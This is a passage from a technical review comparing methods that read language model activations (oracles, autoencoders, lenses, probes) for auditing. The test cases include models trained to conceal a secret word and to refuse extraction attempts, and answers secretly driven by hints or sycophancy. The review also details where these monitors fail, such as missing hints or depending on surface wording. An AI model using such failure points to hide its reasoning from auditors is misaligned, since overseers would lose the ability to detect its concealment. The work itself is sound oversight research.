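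Descriptions of the difference named the secret word for most Taboo models. The most informative positions came before the user's message, so the word could be recovered without a carefully designed prompt or any output from the model. The successes for "book" and "song" are weaker evidence than the others, because the verbalizers often mentioned "book", and less often "song", whatever the secret word was.

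On the risky-advice models, the Activation Difference Lens averaged 3.55 out of 5, an activation oracle 3.18, the autoencoder 2.67, and an agent that could only question the models 1.80. The autoencoder's descriptions usually opened with a label such as "blog-style article" and mentioned financial advice only in passing, and the agent reading them mistook the label for the main finding.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also continued the reinforcement learning on differences, adding a bonus whenever a description named the right word. For seven secret words held out of training, the share of descriptions naming the word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 percent on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9 to 10.0 percent on Gemma-3-12B. The Qwen verbalizer rarely named another model's secret word, so it had not simply learned to guess common nouns. But it mentioned hints and secrecy less often than before, by 9 percentage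 points on average, so naming the secret had partly replaced describing the behaviour that concealed it.

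## Checking that a description comes from the activation

A verbalizer that reports "black hole" for the black-hole prompt may have found the concept in the activation, or it may have recovered the prompt through text inversion and solved the riddle itself. It may also have found only a trace of astronomy and supplied the rest from its own knowledge. The output is the same in all three cases, and researchers can rarely observe what an activation contains, so they need tests whose results would differ between the cases.

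### What the text alone gives away

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if it can be obtained from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They first asked whether a verbalizer needs privileged information to pass a common test. The test covers six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport and a star's constellation. The target model reads a text about the subject, and the verbalizer has to give the fact within 20 tokens.

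One experiment compared Patchscopes and a decoder trained on the *LatentQA* questions with a baseline that received the text and the question but no activation. The target, the verbalizer and the baseline all started from the same model. The table gives average accuracy over the six kinds of fact.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 64% | 68% |
| *LatentQA* decoder | 64% | 61% |
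| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |

Patchscopes did worst, even though it was again counted as correct if its answer from any layer was right. On Llama, the trained decoder scored 7 percentage points above the baseline on athletes' positions and 8 above on their sports, but 13 below on the countries that foods come from.

The text is enough to answer the questions, so the test cannot show whether the decoder used what the target model had computed. To see whether text inversion was feasible, Li and colleagues trained separate models to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations at layer 15, then had an ordinary copy of Llama answer from the reconstruction. With activations from all positions, this also averaged 64 percent. With a single activation, the score was about 30 percent using the better of their two inverters, compared with 38 percent for Patchscopes. Patchscopes averaged 10 percent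 when it was also limited to one source layer and one attempt.

### Whose knowledge the answer reflects

In this study, a decoder from a different model family could barely read the activations, so it could not solve the problem of shared knowledge. A Ministral decoder working on Llama's activations scored at most 20 percent on any kind of fact. Li and colleagues therefore kept the same model family and gave the target facts that the decoder did not know. They fine-tuned target models on three versions of biographies of invented people, with details such as each person's country and favourite food. In the first version, the details suit the person's name. The second shuffles the details among the people, and the third uses made-up names and details.

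The *LatentQA* decoder for Llama named the right country 72 percent of the time on the first version and 3 percent of the time on the shuffled version. Its answers about the shuffled biographies matched the original details better than the details the target model had learned, so it had mostly been guessing from the names. Patchscopes correctly identified 24 percent of the shuffled sports and 27 percent of the board games, probably because it had many attempts and there are few popular sports and board games.

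Every method scored zero on the made-up details, although the target model had learned them. This result is harder to interpret because the decoder had to spell out words it had never seen, and because the activations came only from layers 1 to 15, where the target model may not yet have recalled the details. Activation oracles did recover some details from similar biographies.

The reverse experiment gives clearer evidence. Li and colleagues trained the decoder on made-up biographies and used it to decode activations from an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on them. The *LatentQA* decoder gave the correct details 27 percent of the time on average, and Patchscopes did so 37 percent of the time. Some answers were correct by chance, since each kind of detail had at most ten possible values, but none can have come from anything the target had learned about these people. In a similar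 test where the target had also been trained on the biographies, the averages were 24 and 35 percent, so that training made no visible difference.

### Activation oracles on safety-relevant tasks

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested the public oracles for Qwen3 on questions an auditor might ask. Its longer write-up, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, reports 77 tests on 33 pieces of reasoning about mathematics, physics and logic. A judge model rated 49.4 percent of the responses as generic. A typical generic response described the model as "uncertain about the accuracy of its initial calculation", which would fit almost any mathematics problem.

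More specific answers were often wrong. On a problem about arranging plates, the oracle's answer described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". The idea of arrangements apparently came from the activation, while the oracle fabricated the letters.

Three further tests used questions that could not be answered from the nearby text. In the first, Qwen3-32B had to solve arithmetic problems without writing out its reasoning, and the oracle had to predict the result. The oracle answered "the number 10" or "value of 12" whether the correct result was 138 or −8369.

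The second test used prompts in which a hint about the user's preference reversed the model's answer, but the model's written reasoning never mentioned the user. Given activations from the whole response, the oracle distinguished these cases from ordinary ones with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. A probe reached 0.77 on the same activations, but the researchers tested it on its own training examples, so that figure is probably too high.

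The third test used puzzles with missing information. In one pair of prompts, the complete version gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the incomplete one gave only its floor area. The researchers collected 54 neutral fragments of the model's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and had the oracle read the activations at those fragments. They also inserted the fragments from the complete version into the model's reasoning on the incomplete one, so that the oracle read activations on the same words in a different context.

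| Puzzle | Words at the reading position | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Inserted from the complete version | 57% |

When the words were identical, the oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases, and it correctly named the missing information at most once. Its answers evidently depended on the words. However, the activations at these few words may not have encoded the fact that information was missing. A linear probe that could separate the two conditions would show that the activations contained a difference the oracle could have detected.

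In the backtracking study, the oracle had to explain why a model that seemed to have finished then wrote something like "Wait" and reconsidered. It gave a correct and specific reason for 230 of 2,300 such moments. The researchers then removed the cases that a language model could explain from the preceding text, which left about 100. They also gave a language model only the words at the reading position, and it explained none of 181 cases. When it also saw the user's question, it explained 51.

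The researchers then edited the earlier reasoning to give the model a different reason to reconsider, but kept the words at the reading position the same. In one case, the model had checked that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity. After the edit, it checked only the last digit, and the oracle's answer changed from algebraic identities to uncertainty about the other digits. Of the 15 edited cases, the oracle updated its answer correctly in eight, kept it in five, and changed it to a wrong one in two. All eight correct updates repeated a keyword from just before the reading position. Text inversion would produce this pattern, but an oracle that read the model's actual reason might use the same keyword.

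The oracles did show some evidence of using the activation on narrower tasks. When choosing among four reasons for backtracking, they were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for a language model that saw only the same words. The test had 15 questions, so the difference is three correct answers. The oracles were also better than a language model at predicting the neighbouring tokens in a piece of reasoning, which is close to what they were trained to do.

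The best evidence comes from a steering test. When a weak "pirate" direction was added to the model's activations, the oracle mentioned "the mysteries of the sea", although the model's output still looked normal. A language model that read the output did not detect the change, so the oracle must have detected it in the activations.

The study suggests that training oracles on reasoning text and teaching them to express uncertainty could fix much of this. *Building Better Activation Oracles* made several changes to the training, including using text written by the target model, and reports that the oracles became more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

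### A checking procedure

Each of these steps rules out a different explanation for a correct description.

1. Ask the question without any activation. An answer that the decoder still gives comes from its own knowledge or from the wording of the question.
2. Insert an activation from a different input. If the answer stays the same, it does not depend on what this particular activation contains.
3. Change the model's internal state while keeping the text the same. If the description changes accordingly, text inversion cannot explain it.
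4. Make the method choose between the true description and false but plausible ones. This denies credit to descriptions that are vague or only on the right topic.

The safety-task study applied the first step to questions about topics that Chinese models censor. The oracle, a fine-tuned Qwen model, detected censorship in five of nine answers when given activations and in seven of nine without them. Its training had apparently made the model more willing to discuss these topics, so its answers revealed little about the activations.

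For the second step, a real activation from another prompt is a better comparison than random numbers, which may disrupt the decoder. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026), the receiving model got 8.8 percent of answers right with no insertion and none right with random vectors of normal length, so beating a random vector is too easy a test. Inserting the receiving model's own activations left accuracy at exactly 8.8 percent, which shows that the insertion procedure itself did no harm.

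The third step is difficult because, in an unmodified model, the text fully determines the activations. Identical words at the reading position can have different activations, as in the puzzles, but only if the earlier text differs. To get different activations from the same text, researchers have to add a vector to the activations or change the model's weights. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proposes steering a model towards different personas on an unchanged transcript. Anyone who reads only the transcript could then identify the persona no better than chance. A separate test, such as judging the text the model goes on to write, should confirm that the steering worked.

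Denamganaï also applied the second and fourth steps to public natural language autoencoders. For each of 96 conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts of it, and then up to eight fluent rivals for each account with one or two claims changed. Another language model read the autoencoder's explanation and picked the account that it supported. The gain from the explanation is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0} ,$$

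where $s$ is the average share of rivals ranked below the true account and $s_0$ is the same share with an explanation from another conversation. The comparison with $s_0$ matters because edited accounts can give themselves away. For Qwen2.5-7B, $s_0$ was 0.563, although chance is 0.5.

With an $s$ of 0.615, the explanations had a gain of 12 percent, compared with 99.7 percent for the transcript. Their gain was 73 percent when the rivals were true accounts of other conversations. The explanations contained enough to identify the conversation, but little that could distinguish true claims about it from false ones.

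A list of possible answers also helps to estimate an oracle's confidence. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, recommend scoring each answer directly when such a list is available. For free text, agreement among twenty sampled answers was the best calibrated measure of confidence. But agreement does not show that an answer comes from the activation, since the samples would also agree if the oracle output "10" for every problem.

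### A worked example

Suppose an oracle answers 200 questions about unstated intermediates. Each question has one true option and one plausible false option. The scores in this table are invented.

| Input besides the question | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| Activation from another prompt | 60% |
| The prompt as text, without an activation | 76% |
| The right activation | 80% |

The oracle's gain over the swapped activation is $(0.80 - 0.60)/(1 - 0.60) = 0.50$, so it clearly extracts something from the activation. Its gain over the text-only baseline is only $(0.80 - 0.76)/(1 - 0.76) \approx 0.17$, a difference of eight questions. If the oracle and the baseline disagreed on 28 questions and the oracle was right on 18, chance would produce a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five. The test would therefore not show that the oracle reports anything a reader could not infer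 from the prompt.

The size of this gain also depends on which model reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had Qwen3-8B guess a blogger's age, a book's historical period or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, it guessed better from an autoencoder's descriptions than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, did much better from the text alone than Qwen did from either source. The descriptions revealed nothing that was missing from the text, though they may have revealed something that Qwen represents but does not report when asked.

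### Sources of known answers

Scoring a description requires a case in which the researchers already know the correct answer. Each way of obtaining one has its own weakness.

| Source | What the researcher knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained to hold a secret | The secret | The training may leave unusually strong traces |
| Injected concept | The vector added | The activation may be unlike any natural one |
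| Second run with one change | Whether the change affects the output | The activation may not record the cause |
| Model built to follow a given algorithm | The whole computation | Ordinary models may work differently |
| Task with known steps | The steps a person would expect | The model may take a different route |

When models have different secret words, researchers can check whether the descriptions of each model name its own word more often than another model's. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested twelve such models. The descriptions named a model's own word at 14 to 27 percent of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8 percent. This comparison is necessary because a verbalizer can use a word often even when it isn't the secret. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found "book" in 40 percent of descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B models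 that had other secrets.

Secrets of this kind may be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow subject changes activations even on the first few tokens of unrelated text. Simple tools can identify the subject from that change. Success on such models is therefore weak evidence that a method would find what a model learned during ordinary, varied training.

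Injecting a concept leaves the input text unchanged, but the injected vector has to make the model talk about the concept. Bazzani and Mossing excluded "xylophones" from their tests because the vector did not make Qwen talk about xylophones. The result also depends on which layer the verbalizer reads. They injected concepts at layer 12, and their standard autoencoder reported them more reliably from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24, where it was trained.

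Running a model again without part of the prompt can show whether that part caused its answer. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading hint to see whether the hint changed the answer. Someone who knows the subject could guess that it had whenever the hint pointed to a wrong option, so some comparisons used only wrong hints. On one of the two question sets, a linear probe separated hint-driven answers from the rest with a score of 0.73 on Qwen2.5-7B, where 0.5 is chance. None of the autoencoder's 465 explanations mentioned a hint, even though the probe's result shows that the activations contained relevant information.

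Without such a probe, a failure may mean only that the activation does not contain information about what would have happened under other conditions. Bazzani and Mossing raise this possibility for their own hint test, on which further training of the autoencoder did not help. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* instead gets known answers from activation patching. It trained models to predict whether a patch would change Qwen3-8B's output, and Qwen3-8B itself made the best predictions.

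Researchers can also build a model whose computation they know in full. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin Moreno and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers to follow specified algorithms while keeping their weights similar to those of ordinary models. The models were built to test methods that search for a network's circuits, but researchers could also check a description of an activation against the known algorithm.

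Tasks with known steps are the easiest to produce, but their results are also the easiest to misread. As Denamganaï describes, the benchmark WorkspaceBench counts "iron" as the correct intermediate when a model gives "Fe" as the symbol for element 26. If the model may have learned to go directly from 26 to "Fe", a verbalizer could score a point for reporting a step the model never took, while one that correctly reported no such step would lose the point. Bazzani and Mossing use an even looser standard for mathematics problems, where a judge accepts any plausible description of how the model found its answer.

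An intervention can show whether the model takes an intermediate step. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the internal feature for Texas with the one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This result justifies counting "Texas" as a correct answer from a verbalizer on this prompt. The researchers would have to repeat the test for another two-step question.

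## The methods compared on the same tasks

Most of the scores so far come from studies that each chose their own models, layers and questions. If a probe reaches 99 percent in one study and an oracle 14 percent in another, the gap may mainly reflect how hard the tasks were. A few studies have run two or more methods on the same activations. In these, a linear probe trained for the exact property being tested usually did at least as well as any readout in words. But training such a probe requires knowing in advance what to look for.

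### A secret word that a probe finds and an oracle does not name

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) applied probes, the logit lens and activation oracles to models with a secret word. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B on the Taboo game, each with one of five words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". Half the copies give clues without saying the word, and the other half refuse when someone tries to extract it. They recorded activations while the models gave a hint, faced attempts to extract the word, thought about it silently, replied with a fixed neutral sentence such as "I understand", or answered an unrelated question such as 15 times 27.

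A linear probe on the average activation over the reply identified the secret word, or the absence of one, more than 98 percent of the time in every situation. Bersia and Gaintseva also applied the logit lens to the difference between a fine-tuned copy's average activation and the original model's, to remove what all replies have in common. Its results were much less consistent. The secret word ranked high when the clue-giving copies gave hints, but for extraction attempts and unrelated questions its rank was sometimes close to that of a baseline with shuffled labels, especially in the copies trained to refuse. An oracle trained on the original Qwen named the word 93 percent of the time when the clue-giving copies gave hints, but did worse on the copies trained to refuse.

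The probe's score probably overstates its lead. Its training and test data both include activations from the same 20 copies, so it may partly be detecting side effects of fine-tuning that are specific to each copy. That would explain how it can identify "leaf" while the model multiplies 15 by 27. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this problem. They also trained probes on one type of copy and tested them on others, and report that this worked for many combinations. Side effects unique to each copy therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although this second test did not include the unrelated questions.

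They then trained new oracles on activations from the fine-tuned copies, but these did worse than the original oracle at reading clue-giving copies trained only on the game. The original oracle named the word 94 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for oracles trained on a copy with a different word and 35 percent for oracles trained on a copy with the same word.

An oracle is a language model, so the researchers could apply a probe and the logit lens to its activations to find where the word was lost. The table shows the results at layer 33. The ranks are medians for the clue-giving copies on "leaf", the word with the worst ranks, out of a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. The probe accuracies cover all five words, with chance at 20 percent.

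| What the model was doing | Probe accuracy in the "leaf" oracle | Rank of "leaf", original oracle | Rank of "leaf", "leaf" oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a hint | 93% | 3 | 8,788 |
| Thinking silently | 97% | 11 | 12,100 |
| Facing extraction attempts | 90% | 93 | 26,700 |
| Replying with a neutral sentence | 100% | 5,842 | 114,400 |
| Answering an unrelated question | 67% | 61,700 | 100,500 |

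For hints, the probe reached 94 percent accuracy in the original oracle and was almost as accurate in the "leaf" oracle. The "leaf" oracle still contained information that identified the secret but no longer turned that information into the word. Removing the effect of fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 raised the word's probability more consistently than removing it from any other range of layers. When one model held both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle favoured "moon" and the "moon" oracle favoured "leaf".

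A possible explanation is that every activation in the oracle's training carried the same trace of "leaf". Because the trace never varied, it did not help answer any training question, so the oracle may have learned to discount it. The study covers only five words and one base model, but the same problem could arise if oracles were trained directly on activations from fine-tuned models, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes. Mixing many models with different secrets might prevent this, since no single trace would then be constant.

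### How far better training takes an oracle

*Building Better Activation Oracles* changed the oracle's training one step at a time and measured the effect on AObench, a suite of eleven tasks. In some tasks, the oracle must identify a secret word, a hidden number, or the answer the model would give if someone interrupted its reasoning. Others measure whether the oracle's statements are specific and free of obvious errors. One task supplies activations from identical words in different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ, so an oracle that recovers only the words would fail.

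The table gives average scores, where 0 corresponds to guessing. The second and third rows each change one part of the original recipe.

| Training | AObench score |
|---|---|
| Original recipe | 0.244 |
| Text prediction on the target model's own reasoning instead of web text | 0.274 |
| New questions instead of *LatentQA* | 0.310 |
| All changes, including several layers and a stronger injection | 0.435 |

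The new questions made the largest difference. The activations often do not contain the answers to the *LatentQA* questions, so training on them may teach the oracle to guess. For the new set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a passage of the target model's reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that part.

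Despite the higher total, the oracle often remained vague: the score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to only 0.205.

The researchers also trained oracles directly on a set of difficult tasks about written reasoning, published by Ivanova and colleagues. These oracles quite consistently matched linear probes but never significantly beat them. The study doesn't report scores for individual tasks, so it is unclear how close the match was. Even so, when a question has a fixed set of answers and enough labelled examples, an oracle seems to require more resources than a linear probe without being more accurate. The result does not cover questions such as why a model changed its answer, where nobody can list the possible explanations in advance.

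In an early comparison, the researchers trained a model on the same objective but gave it the text the target model had read so far instead of the activations. This text-only model performed about as well as an oracle. They do not consider this strong evidence, but it is consistent with the text-only baseline matching the *LatentQA* decoder on Llama.

### Three readouts of the same activation

The line-up test, in which a judge picks the true account of a conversation from among similar but false ones, works for any text about an activation. Denamganaï used it to compare three readouts of Gemma-3-12B: an autoencoder's explanations, an activation oracle's answers, and the top 30 tokens of the logit lens. The gain over readouts from other conversations was 26 percent for the explanations, 19 percent for the oracle's answers, and at most 7 percent for the token lists.

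Denamganaï also tested a linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B. The researcher could not train it on the claims in the line-ups, and instead trained it on 700 other conversations to predict a general numerical summary of the text. The probe's gain was 17 percent, but it fell to 5 percent, indistinguishable from no gain, after a language model reworded the true account. The autoencoder's explanations kept their gain of about 12 percent after the rewording. The probe seems to have relied mostly on wording, while the explanations preserved a little about the claims. With 96 conversations, however, the difference between the two on reworded accounts was not statistically significant.

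These line-ups cannot show that reading activations is better than reading text, because the transcript already settles which account is true. Let $Y$ be the truth of an account, $Z$ the explanation, $h$ the activation and $T$ the transcript up to that point. If $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another, then

$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;h) \le I(Y;T) .$$

The explanation depends only on the activation. The activation depends on the transcript and on the model's weights, which contain nothing about this conversation. Each step can therefore lose information about $Y$ but cannot add any. The inequality limits what a text contains, not how easily a reader can use it, so an explanation could still state something a weak reader would have missed in the transcript.

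The inequality does not apply to the test of whether a hint caused the model's answer, because the transcript does not show whether it did. The results on Gemma followed the same pattern as those on Qwen. A linear probe on Gemma scored 0.87 on one set of questions and 0.76 on the other, but none of the autoencoder's 630 explanations mentioned the hint. The gain was at most 8 percent for judges that read the explanations and at most 5 percent for those that read the oracle's answers or the token lists.

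Even in an easier version of the test, judges could rarely tell from the readouts which type of hint the prompt contained, although the prompt states it openly. The readouts therefore miss more than subtle facts about causes. But Denamganaï read the activations just before the model wrote its answer, a position chosen because the probe worked best there on Qwen. Explanations at the hint's own tokens might well have mentioned the hint.

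The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the other two methods. The oracle received only the request "Describe this text.", which is not one of its training questions. In the hint test it read layer 32, although it was trained on layers 12, 24 and 36. The logit lens supplied a raw list of tokens from one layer. Denamganaï therefore treats the lens's results as a lower bound and the oracle's results as a measure of one way of using it.

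### Token lists and their summaries

WorkspaceBench, by Blank, Bhatia, Ong and Nanda, is more favorable to token lenses. It scores readouts from Qwen3.6-27B on whether they include an intermediate, such as "iron", that appears in neither the prompt nor the model's continuation. It uses only questions that the model answers correctly more than 80 percent of the time without written reasoning.

According to Denamganaï, WorkspaceBench applies the logit lens at many layers and uses a language model to turn the tokens into concepts before scoring. This step makes methods that return single tokens much more competitive. The autoencoders' readouts contained much of the targeted content, but nearly all of them also included at least one claim that contradicted the surrounding text.

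A verbalizer therefore seems to have an advantage over a token list partly because it combines the pieces of an intermediate, which another language model can do afterwards from the list. That model can also add its own knowledge, as the judge in the filler experiments did when it worked out atomic numbers from element names. Blank and colleagues chose many of the intermediates by inferring them from the prompt, and a language model that read only the prompt was a strong baseline.

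### What agreement between two readouts is worth

When two methods return the same content, each does not necessarily confirm the other. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the logit lens with Patchscopes on 8,864 steps of written reasoning from three models to find out at which steps a model had already settled on the correct answer.

Patchscopes and the logit lens agreed on 75.6 percent of steps at middle layers and 74.7 percent at the final layer. In almost all the other cases, only Patchscopes detected the answer. The logit lens alone detected it in 0.0 percent of steps at middle layers and 1.5 percent at the final layer. Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is conservative, meaning it misses some answers but rarely detects one that Patchscopes does not.

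The agreement in the middle layers could also come entirely from steps where neither method detected the answer. If the logit lens never detected it and Patchscopes detected it at 24.4 percent of steps, the two would still agree on 75.6 percent. Ruling this out requires knowing how often both methods detected the answer. The additional detections by Patchscopes may also be wrong, because its second run can work out an answer from an activation that holds only part of the problem.

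Li and colleagues found much closer agreement between the logit lens and the tuned lens, at least 99.2 percent in each of four combinations of model and task. But both lenses end in the unembedding, so they can miss the same content. Their agreement is therefore less informative than agreement between methods that are likely to make different mistakes.

### The families side by side

The next table compares the families of methods. Its compute figures are for the open models discussed in earlier sections and depend heavily on model size and number of layers.

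| Family | What must be known beforehand | Content it can report | Several positions | Cost | Typical error | Check it most needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token lenses | Nothing | Tokens | Reads each separately | No training for the logit lens; a fitted matrix per layer for others | A fragment that the reader completes by guessing | Swap the direction and see whether the output changes |
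| Word and phrase lenses | A vocabulary, or a way to propose phrases | Names and short phrases | Reads each separately | Minutes to thousands of GPU-hours | The right phrase is not a candidate, or a related one scores higher | Keep the candidates and use another prompt's activation |
| Linear probes | The property, with labelled examples | Categories, numbers and probabilities | Can combine them, but may then compute the answer itself | Little compute, but labels can be expensive | Detects something that merely accompanies the property | Test on new kinds of input, then intervene |
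| Activation patching | A hypothesis, expressed as a pair of prompts | Whether a difference affects the output | Can replace any group together | A model run for every patch | Misses backup copies, or activates an unused pathway | Patch in both directions and in groups |
| Self-description elicitation | A suitable prompt | Words and sentences | Usually reads one activation | No training, but many runs to try layers and prompts | Familiar associations replace the content | Run the same prompt without the activation |
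| Verbalizers | Training examples, or a reconstruction objective | Open-ended descriptions | Oracles accept many; autoencoders usually read one | About 10 to 600 GPU-hours | False details, or answers worked out from recovered text | Compare with a text-only baseline and swapped activations |

Researchers can also combine the families of methods, for example by using activation patching to test whether the content a verbalizer describes affects the model's answer.

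### Why the results conflict

A probe and a verbalizer face different tasks even when they read the same activation. The probe for the secret words had only six options, which were the five words and the original model without a secret. The oracle could answer with any word and was not given the list of options. In the hint test, the probe was trained on labelled examples of the distinction it was tested on, while nothing directed the autoencoder to mention the hint. A fairer comparison would give the verbalizer the same options, or ask it directly about the hint.

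The scoring rule can also reverse a conclusion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* tested whether an oracle can detect sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The original oracle's yes-or-no answers were right half the time, no better than guessing, because it tended to answer "No". But its score for "Yes" minus its score for "No" was higher for a sycophantic case than for an ordinary one 83 percent of the time. Suppose this difference is −1 for every sycophantic response and −3 for every ordinary one. The oracle then always answers "No", although a threshold of −2 would separate the cases perfectly. Training a probe sets its threshold automatically, so comparing a probe's accuracy with an oracle's makes the oracle look worse than it is.

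Some scoring rules permit a method to give no answer. On the Taboo task in the same study, an oracle named the secret word 46.6 percent of the time when it had to answer every question. When the researchers accepted an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3 percent of the accepted answers were right, but only 19.4 percent of the questions had an accepted answer, so the oracle answered about 18 percent of all questions correctly. Which rule is better depends on whether a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

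A method's score also depends on how many positions it reads. When asked why Qwen3-8B was about to reconsider its reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The text baseline was Qwen3-8B answering the same question from the full text. The oracle scored below this baseline with one activation, matched it with about 20, and beat it with 50.

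The choice of layer can also limit a method, as in the comparison of Concept Lens with a public oracle lens that reads only one layer. However, *Oracle Lens*, a public release for Qwen3.6-27B, includes a version that reads every fourth layer from 20 to 60. That version explains 17.8 percent of the variance on average, close to the 18.8 percent of the best single-layer version.

The studies define a correct answer differently. In the line-ups, a correct answer identifies what was said in the conversation. In the secret-word tests, it identifies what fine-tuning added to the model, and in the hint test, it identifies what caused the model's answer. The autoencoder for Gemma did best of the three readouts on the line-ups, but its output never mentioned the hint, so its rank on one kind of question did not predict its performance on another.
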